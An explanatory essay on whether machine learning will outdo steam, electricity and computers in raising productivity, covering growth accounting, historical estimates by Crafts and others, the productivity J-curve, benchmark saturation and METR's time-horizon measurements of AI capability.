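# Whether machine learning will keep improving and outdo earlier technologies in science, manufacturing and business

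## What would it mean for machine learning to surpass existing technologies?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules by hand. Banks use it to flag fraudulent card payments, weather services use it to predict storms, and AI companies use it to build chatbots and programs that write code. Forecasters usually predict that machine learning systems will keep improving and that they will raise productivity in science, manufacturing and business by more than the technologies already in use there, and perhaps by more than steam, electricity or computers once did.

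Either part could be true without the other. Systems could improve for years while national output barely changed, and a technology that stopped improving tomorrow could still raise output for decades as firms learned how to use it. Much of the disagreement about AI's prospects comes from people using "better" and "more productive" in different senses, so both terms need to be defined first.

### From classifiers to agents

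To detect card fraud, a programmer could write a rule by hand, such as "flag any large payment made abroad at night". Machine learning starts instead from past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. The programmer picks a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The bank then applies the function to new payments. Many systems in factories and laboratories still work this way, with one model making one kind of prediction, such as when a bearing will fail.

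Deep learning applies the same idea to functions made of many layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. These features emerge as training adjusts the strength of the connections, without anyone specifying them.

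Generative AI systems use deep learning on a very large scale to produce text, code, images or actions. Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Some models write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computing power but helps with hard problems. An agent is a generative AI model connected to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a memory, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

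The bearing model and the agent are both machine learning, but a result about one need not carry over to the other.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It can rise for reasons that have little to do with invention. If a bakery buys a second oven identical to its first, each baker makes more loaves an hour, so labour productivity rises without any improvement in the ovens. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists other possible causes, including better skills, better management and economies of scale.

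Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The standard way of calculating it, growth accounting, goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957. Solow wrote output as Q = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. Because A multiplies the whole function, a rise in A means more output from the same machines and the same workers. Turning the equation into growth rates gives:

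output growth = (labour share × labour growth) + (capital share × capital growth) + total factor productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of income that go to workers and to owners of capital, and they add up to one. They are used to estimate how much output rises when one input rises by 1%, which is harder to observe. This works only if markets are competitive and doubling every input doubles output. Where firms have market power, the estimates are somewhat off, and the error ends up in total factor productivity.

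In 2025, for example, output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6%, labour input 1.1% and capital input 2.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Shares of about 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital fit the published figures. Labour therefore contributed 0.6 × 1.1, or 0.66 percentage points of output growth, and capital contributed 0.4 × 2.7, or 1.08. Together they explain about 1.7 points and leave roughly 0.9 unexplained. This remainder is total factor productivity growth, which the bureau puts at 0.8% using unrounded data.

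Labour productivity grew 2.2% in the same year. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 percentage points, more capital per hour worked contributed 0.9, and a more skilled or experienced workforce contributed 0.4. These don't add up to exactly 2.2 because of rounding.

*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can raise output. When firms buy AI systems and the computers to run them, they add capital, and output moves up along the existing production curve. When they use the systems to organise work better or to invent things, the whole curve shifts up. Labour productivity rises in both cases, but total factor productivity rises only when the curve shifts. A claim that AI raised productivity may therefore be true of labour productivity but false of total factor productivity. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, interprets the 2025 figures in roughly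 this way, with capital spending, including spending on AI, supporting labour productivity while total factor productivity slowed.

Neither measure identifies a cause, though. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, so better management or a shift of workers towards more efficient firms would raise it just as AI would.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

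A claim that machine learning outperforms existing technology could rest on any of three comparisons. The first compares a machine learning system with the technique already used for the same job. The second compares a person who has the system with a person who has ordinary tools. The third compares AI's contribution to a country's growth with the contributions of steam, electricity or computers.

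Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between machine learning and an older method. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has long used a model that computes the weather from the laws of physics. In February 2025 it put a machine learning model, trained on how past weather developed, into daily service alongside the older one. The new model beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025).

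The new model clearly outperformed the old one, with some qualifications. Its grid was coarser, with points 28 km apart rather than 9 km. Both models also started from the same estimate of current conditions, which combines about 60 million observations with an earlier short-term forecast. Machine learning has therefore surpassed the older technology at producing the forecast but still depends on it for the starting conditions, which ECMWF prepares with physics-based methods even for the later version that produces dozens of forecasts at once.

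The two headline numbers also measure different things. The 20% is a gain in capability, meaning what the system can do, while the factor of 1,000 is a gain in efficiency, meaning how little energy or money each result takes. Neither measures productivity, which is the value of all output relative to the hours worked or to all the inputs used. Using one input more efficiently raises productivity only in proportion to that input's share of total cost. If electricity made up 5% of a forecasting centre's budget (an invented figure), cutting the electricity bill a thousandfold would save just under 5% of the budget.

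The link between capability and productivity is just as loose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful it will be in practice, partly because the tests leave out the complications of real work. The report calls this an "evaluation gap".

Comparisons of workers with and without AI come closer to measuring productivity because they include the person using the tool. The same survey cites studies in which software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster on average than developers without them. The saving across all their work can be smaller. If a developer spends two days of a five-day week on such tasks, and the assistant cuts that time by a quarter, it saves half a day, or 10% of the week. Output rises only if the developer uses that time for something useful, and the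 saving shrinks if colleagues spend longer checking the code. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, accepts the measured gains in settings such as customer support but warns that gains on tasks do not automatically become profits in the aggregate.

### Why a clear win can vanish in the national figures

A machine learning method can greatly outperform an older one yet add little to national output, mainly because the industry using it is a small part of the economy. Economists estimate the national effect with a rule of thumb called Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, the immediate effect of a productivity gain in one industry is roughly the gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a fraction of national output, which is called its Domar weight.

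The fraction is tiny for weather forecasting. The United States had about 10,700 jobs for atmospheric scientists in 2025, at median pay of $99,070, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Atmospheric Scientists, Including Meteorologists*. Their wages total about $1 billion in an economy of some $30 trillion, the round figure in RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows*.

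A more generous estimate would count the whole budget of the federal agency that runs the National Weather Service, although the agency also manages fisheries and oceans. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* reports that a House committee's bill would give the agency nearly $6.5 billion for 2027, or about 0.02% of the economy. If machine learning made the entire agency 50% more productive, national output would rise once, by about 0.01%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made a change nearly twenty times as large when it revised its figure for total factor productivity growth in 2024 from 1.3% to 1.5%, nine months after publishing it. Even the 0.01% gain overstates what would show up directly in the bureau's main productivity figures, because they exclude general government.

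The rule has known weaknesses. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, the economists who extended Hulten's theorem point out that the US electricity industry has about the same sales share as Walmart, roughly 3%, yet a shock to electricity would surely affect the economy differently. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, show that investment can make an industry's effect on output last beyond the year of the shock. The rule fits forecasts especially poorly because public agencies give many of them away, so sales understate their value to airlines, farms and insurers. Still, those users would have to gain $30 billion a year, more than four times the agency's budget, for national output to rise by even 0.1%.

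Even dull improvements can add a lot to output when they occur in large industries. A 3% productivity gain across a third of the economy would add about 1% to output, roughly a hundred times the effect of the 50% gain in forecasting.

### General-purpose technologies

Steam, electricity and computers did not stay in one small industry, and economists have a name for technologies of that kind. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, introduced the idea. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a later paper with the same short title, restate it as three criteria:

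- The technology spreads to most sectors.
- It keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- It makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

A technology that meets the last criterion can produce larger gains than its share of the economy would suggest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg illustrate this with the electric motor. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to the engine. Small electric motors let owners put each machine wherever the flow of work required it. Much of the gain came from the new layouts, which somebody had to design, and cheaper power alone would not have produced it.

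Zeytoon-Nejad holds that AI meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology. That is plausible, but Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so the category has no sharp boundary. Bekar and co-authors argue for defining these technologies by their technical characteristics and not by their economic effects. They have good reason to, because if a large effect on growth were part of the definition, saying that a general-purpose technology will transform growth would be true by definition and would predict nothing. Under a technical definition, AI can belong to the category and still contribute less than electricity did, so the size of its effect has to be measured separately.

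### What would count as evidence

Successive systems would support the forecast of continued improvement by doing better on the same tasks, completing longer ones, or reaching the same level of performance at a lower price. The tasks must be new to the systems, because a model that was trained on the test questions may score well without being more capable. Evidence against the forecast would be several generations of models, each trained with more computing power, that did no better on new and harder tests. A flat score on an old test is not enough, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration, so informed observers have not ruled out either outcome.

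Testing the productivity forecast requires different evidence for comparisons of methods and comparisons of workers. A fair comparison of methods gives both the same job and data, uses the best available version of the older method, and counts the full costs of each. If machine learning's advantage disappears once researchers tune the older method properly, the claim that it is better fails for that job. A good comparison of workers randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, then measures the quality and quantity of what they finish, including time spent on corrections. If people using AI produce drafts faster but finish no more work, that would count against the forecast.

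At the national level, the evidence would be a rise in productivity growth that lasts several years and is largest in the industries that use AI most. Total factor productivity grew 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These averages are a better basis for comparison than any single year. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth, sustained for ten years, would leave output about 5% higher. Growth above the recent average would show that something had changed, but surpassing electricity or computers would be much harder, because machine learning would have to contribute more than they did.

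Evidence that machine learning has fallen short is harder to establish at this level, because a weak result today may only mean that the gains have not arrived yet. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of electrification to around 1894, and productivity growth picked up only after 1915. Statisticians also struggle to measure improvements in quality and convenience, but they had the same trouble with earlier technologies, so the problem does not obviously favour AI in the comparison. A forecaster who appeals to a delay like electrification's should name the year by which the gains ought to be visible, because otherwise no disappointing statistics could count against the forecast.

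## How much did steam, electricity and computers raise productivity, and how long did it take?

At its height, steam added about 0.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. Estimates for electricity in the United States in the 1920s range from 0.14 to almost 1 point a year. Information technology added 1.5 points a year there between 1995 and 2004. By this measure, AI would have to add more than 1.5 points a year to outdo all three.

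Most of the figures come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. In *Growth accounting in economic history*, Crafts and Woltjer (2021) report how much steam, electricity and information technology each contributed to labour productivity growth, all in percentage points a year. Information technology here means computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Years | From using it | From producing it | Total |
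|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929, without spillovers | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929, with spillovers | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, US | 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
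| Information technology, US | 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Information technology, US | 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Information technology, US | 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Spillovers are gains that users make by rearranging their work around the technology, such as those from a better factory layout.

How long a contribution lasts matters as much as its peak. Added up over the years, these figures imply that steam raised British labour productivity by roughly 28% between 1830 and 1910, while electricity raised American labour productivity by about 8% between 1899 and 1941, even counting spillovers, and information technology raised it by about 42% in 38 years. AI would have to add 1.5 percentage points a year for nine years to match information technology's best stretch, and about 0.9 points a year for nearly four decades to match its whole record.

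### How the estimates work

The estimates extend ordinary growth accounting by measuring two effects of a single technology separately. The use effect comes from firms buying more of the technology, which gives each worker more equipment. The production effect comes from manufacturers learning to make the same engine or computer with fewer resources.

contribution = (share of national income earned by the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (the producing industry's sales as a share of GDP × its total factor productivity growth)

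*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied this method to stationary steam engines in Britain from 1870 to 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, and income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a use effect of 0.09 percentage points a year.

He estimated the production effect from the falling cost of steam power. At 1900 prices, a year's supply of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. With about 9.66 million horsepower in use, the lower cost saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this is 0.05 points a year. It brings the total contribution of engines to 0.14 points, and railways added another 0.07.

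The same arithmetic shows why steam raised productivity so little at first. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew slightly faster, at 4.3% a year, but income from engines was only 0.1% of national income, so the use effect was 0.004 percentage points a year.

### How far to trust them

The estimates for electricity are the least certain. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 percentage points a year, more than twice the highest figure in the later table. The 2001 figure is for growth in total output rather than output per hour, but most of the gap comes from spillovers, which he put at 0.7 points in 2001, compared with only about 0.2 in the table.

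The 0.7 figure comes from a comparison of manufacturing industries by the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright. Productivity accelerated most in the industries that went furthest in fitting machines with their own electric motors. David and Wright inferred from this that the motors added 2.4 points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing, which was about 30% of the economy. But industries that bought motors may also have been modernising in other ways, which would make their estimate too high. The 0.7 could also be too low, because it assumes that electricity had no spillovers in offices and shops.

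Price data also make the comparison uneven. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a more powerful machine at the same price counts as more capital, but Crafts had no such price series for steam engines or electric motors. He estimated that the adjustment added just under 0.2 points to information technology's contribution before 1995. Without it, information technology would still have contributed far more than steam in those years, but only about as much as electricity. Crafts and Woltjer doubt that better price data for motors would bring electricity close to information technology's total.

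The result also depends on what counts as part of the technology. In Crafts's 2003 figures, steam contributed 0.38 points a year at its peak, from 1850 to 1870, but 0.26 of that came from railways. Counting railways as a separate invention lowers steam's peak contribution to 0.14 points a year.

Finally, all these contributions are gross, meaning they include the output from investment in steam without subtracting what the same money would have earned in canals or water wheels. The net effect could be much smaller. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had never improved the steam engine.

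Despite this, information technology contributed more from 1995 to 2004 than the highest estimate for electricity. It is much less certain whether electricity or early computing contributed more.

### Why the gains took decades

Watt patented his engine in 1769, and Crafts dates steam's main effect on productivity to about 80 years later. Much of the delay came from the engine's coal consumption. Watt's design burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took the older Newcomen engine 30 pounds, but water power was still cheaper for many users. High-pressure engines cut the amount to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, and in 1870 mining and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power.

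Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to speed up productivity growth, and factories accounted for more of the delay this time. The best-known account is David's *The dynamo and the computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. This could save energy but left the layout unchanged. Later, they gave each machine its own motor, which allowed the freer layouts that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described and lighter, single-storey buildings that cost less to construct. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

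The American surge was not typical, though. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the use of electricity in factories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus. Crafts and Woltjer put total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing at 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, half the American rate for 1919 to 1941. British factories could buy electric motors too, so motors alone can't explain the American surge.

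### Solow's remark about computers

In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist who pioneered growth accounting, wrote in *The New York Times Book Review* that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1998) reviewed the usual explanations. One was that computers were not everywhere, since they made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock.

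Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. By his and Woltjer's estimates, information technology was already adding 0.77 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1995, more than twice what steam ever added. But the rest of the economy had slowed for reasons that had little to do with computers, and US total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% a year in 1960–73 to 0.5% in 1973–89. Solow was right that overall growth looked poor, but it would have looked worse without computers. A new technology can therefore be contributing even when national productivity growth is weak.

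### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, proposed that official productivity statistics are misleading while firms adapt to a new technology. To use the technology well, firms have to redesign processes and train staff. This work creates intangible capital that will raise output for years, but the statistics leave much of it out.

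A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to spend two years rebuilding its procedures around it. The other 90 produce $9 million of goods a year. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, to $90,000. But the ten build $1 million worth of new procedures each year, so true output has not changed.

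In the third year the ten workers return to their old jobs. The new procedures, which cost $2 million in lost output, bring in a 15% return, or $300,000 a year. The firm produces $10.3 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by 14% that year, although true output rises by 3%. Because statisticians never recorded the new procedures as capital, the 3% also appears as total factor productivity growth, when it is an ordinary return on investment.

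Measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point, forming a rough J-curve. Across a whole economy the dip would be much shallower, because only some firms are reorganising at any one time. *The idea of productivity* (2021) uses the term "J-curve" more broadly, for the pattern produced by slow diffusion, slow standardisation and gradually falling costs.

However, the statistics for the first two years would look the same if the ten workers had achieved nothing. The J-curve is a good reason not to write off a technology because of an early slump, but the slump is not evidence that gains are coming. To tell whether they are, economists need to measure separately what firms are building and whether it works.

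### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Even a technology that raises productivity may increase growth only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by how long their effect on growth lasts.

The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, because people could see better and had fewer accidents. Once every workplace had bulbs, output stayed higher but its growth returned to the earlier rate. If bulbs raised output by 2% over twenty years, they would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth during that time.

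The dynamo, which generates electricity, stands for general-purpose technologies. Each improvement it led to, such as the new factory layouts, affected growth temporarily, but together these effects lasted much longer than the bulb's. The microscope stands for inventions that make research more productive. By lowering the cost of new ideas, they can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding uses for them.

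The paper places generative AI in both of the longer-lasting groups. A later journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, updates the evidence to spring 2026. The case for grouping AI with the dynamo is that it is spreading, improving and leading to new products, including coding agents and software that connects AI models to robots. But adoption is still shallow. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms were using AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey put the share at 88%, but it drew heavily on large corporations.

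The case for comparing generative AI to the microscope is that it can sharpen imperfect images, analyse large bodies of text, help to design products and draft papers. These are plausible ways to speed up research, but the article's broad indicators are weak. US patents related to AI rose by about 50% after 2018. However, they mostly measure the invention of AI rather than its use in inventing other things, and the index had reached its new level by 2019, well before ChatGPT. The article also counts about 60 public companies a quarter that mention AI in connection with research, which shows interest more than results. The 2025 paper called the overall evidence "substantial", but "suggestive", the word used in the abstract of the journal version, is more accurate.

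Baily and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Firms that were digital from the start adopt AI easily, but others may not reorganise enough to gain much. Companies are also spending heavily on data centres and power stations that have no other use, and earlier investment booms of this kind did substantial damage when the forecasts behind them proved wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether generative AI learns the underlying structure of what it models or only a "bag of heuristics". The answer matters more for finding fundamental laws than for much applied research, where a good prediction about a new alloy saves an experiment whether or not the model has learned the underlying physics.

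Their most important objection is that recent productivity growth already includes the contributions of computers, the internet and earlier machine learning, which may be fading. Suppose these technologies now add 0.5 percentage points a year and will soon add only 0.2 (invented figures). Generative AI would have to add 0.3 points just to keep growth where it is, so it could match steam's peak contribution without growth accelerating.

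### Can so few cases support a forecast?

Baily and colleagues, adapting a list from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, name 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Crafts and Woltjer compare only steam, electricity and information technology, which were not independent, since steam engines drove dynamos and computers run on electricity. The list also leaves out technologies that people expected to transform the economy but that did not, so a forecaster who uses it to estimate how long such technologies take to raise productivity is looking only at the successes.

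*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classification in which steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies but not methods of invention, while information technology and deep learning are both. On that view, if AI also speeds up research, information technology is the only close precedent for it among the three earlier technologies.

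The length of the delay is unclear even for information technology. Crafts and Woltjer treat it as an exception that brought gains quickly, because it was making a large contribution by the late 1980s and the microchip dates only from 1959. Baily and colleagues treat it as slow, because the transistor existed by the end of the 1940s and productivity surged some fifty years later. Both are right about the dates, but they chose different starting points and different standards for success.

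Estimates of when AI will bring its main productivity gains also depend on which earlier technology is used for comparison and which starting date is chosen. If AI takes 40 years, as electricity did, and the count starts with the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, the main gains would come in the 2050s. The microchip was followed within about 15 years by a period in which information technology added 0.77 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Fifteen years from the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would be 2032.

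It is better to ask whether the causes of past delays still apply. Bontadini and colleagues argue that one of them, the new technology's small share of the economy, does not. Steam took about a century to reach 4% of GDP, whereas software is already at about that level in some economies, so improvements in it have a larger effect from the start. This is a strong argument, but it assumes that AI will improve software in general, and AI may improve only part of it. It also doesn't address the delay in the factories David described, where owners had to work out what to do with the new machines.

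Steam, electricity and computers are a better guide to how much AI might raise productivity than to when. None of them added more than about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for as long as nine years. A forecast of 3 points a year from AI would have no precedent among them, which is a reason to ask for strong evidence but doesn't make the forecast wrong. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, suggests that AI could become the basis of a fourth industrial revolution if it makes research more productive. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that past general-purpose technologies worked gradually, but argues that AI could be revolutionary in a way they were not if it ultimately takes over human work. The three earlier technologies all needed people to run the factories and offices that used them, and much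 of the delay came from how long those people took to reorganise.

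## How fast are machine learning systems improving, and can the measurements be trusted?

The best generative AI models can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The doubling rate is better established than the one-week estimate, and both apply to tasks that a computer can check. Models do worse on work that takes judgement, and METR has too few tasks of that kind to establish a trend. Its tests also provide little information about specialised systems such as ECMWF's weather model.

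### Why benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, published in 2020, covers subjects from astronomy to international law, and random guessing scores 25%. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that its scores no longer show which of the leading models is better.

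Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but scores on those then rise toward the maximum too. On Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, the top score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in a little over a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark.

The puzzle score depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the test. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". Scores for two models are comparable only if both used the same connecting software.

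### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many benchmarks on one scale and is meant to stay useful longer than any single benchmark. The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index by giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can then be compared with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as some models in between were tested on both.

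GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order changes with the subject and the choice of benchmarks. Astra leads in mathematics, but Fable leads on software engineering alone, by 167 to 164. On a rival index described in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra is level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

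Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one point of AI capability also has no fixed size, unlike one degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of heating. A rise from 162 to 166 on an index is an improvement, but nobody can say whether it is twice as large as a rise from 160 to 162. Claims that progress is exponential, or that it has slowed, need a scale on which the sizes of such rises can be compared.

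### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies to make it about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

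METR first hired professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that is less affected by a few very slow attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software tools, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

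probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure estimates β, which sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h, the model's time horizon. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets equals zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

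The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a predicted success rate of 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, it should succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks. The formula assumes a symmetrical curve, so the model should also succeed at 20% of ten-hour tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a model can get better at its hardest tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit both ends separately.

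Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

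### From seven months to 3.6

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. In a later version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues added o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but horizons had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Some of this speed came from the change of tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured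 growth between them faster.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

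If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400 hours, or ten working weeks. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach only about 130 hours. Modest errors in the doubling time therefore change the forecast a great deal. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between fivefold and elevenfold growth a year.

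*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four different curves fit METR's January data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Forecasters have recently guessed too low, though. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by November the figure was about a working week, although on a different set of tasks.

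### How uncertain are the horizons?

METR's estimates become less precise as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
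| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The longest tasks in the January set took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours. Long horizons are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the January tasks.

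The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for that long. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates, so the working-week figure depends on people's guesses about how long the tasks would take.

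*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published in late November, tested how much the trend depends on errors in the measured times people take to do the tasks. It allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose times were guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, because the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

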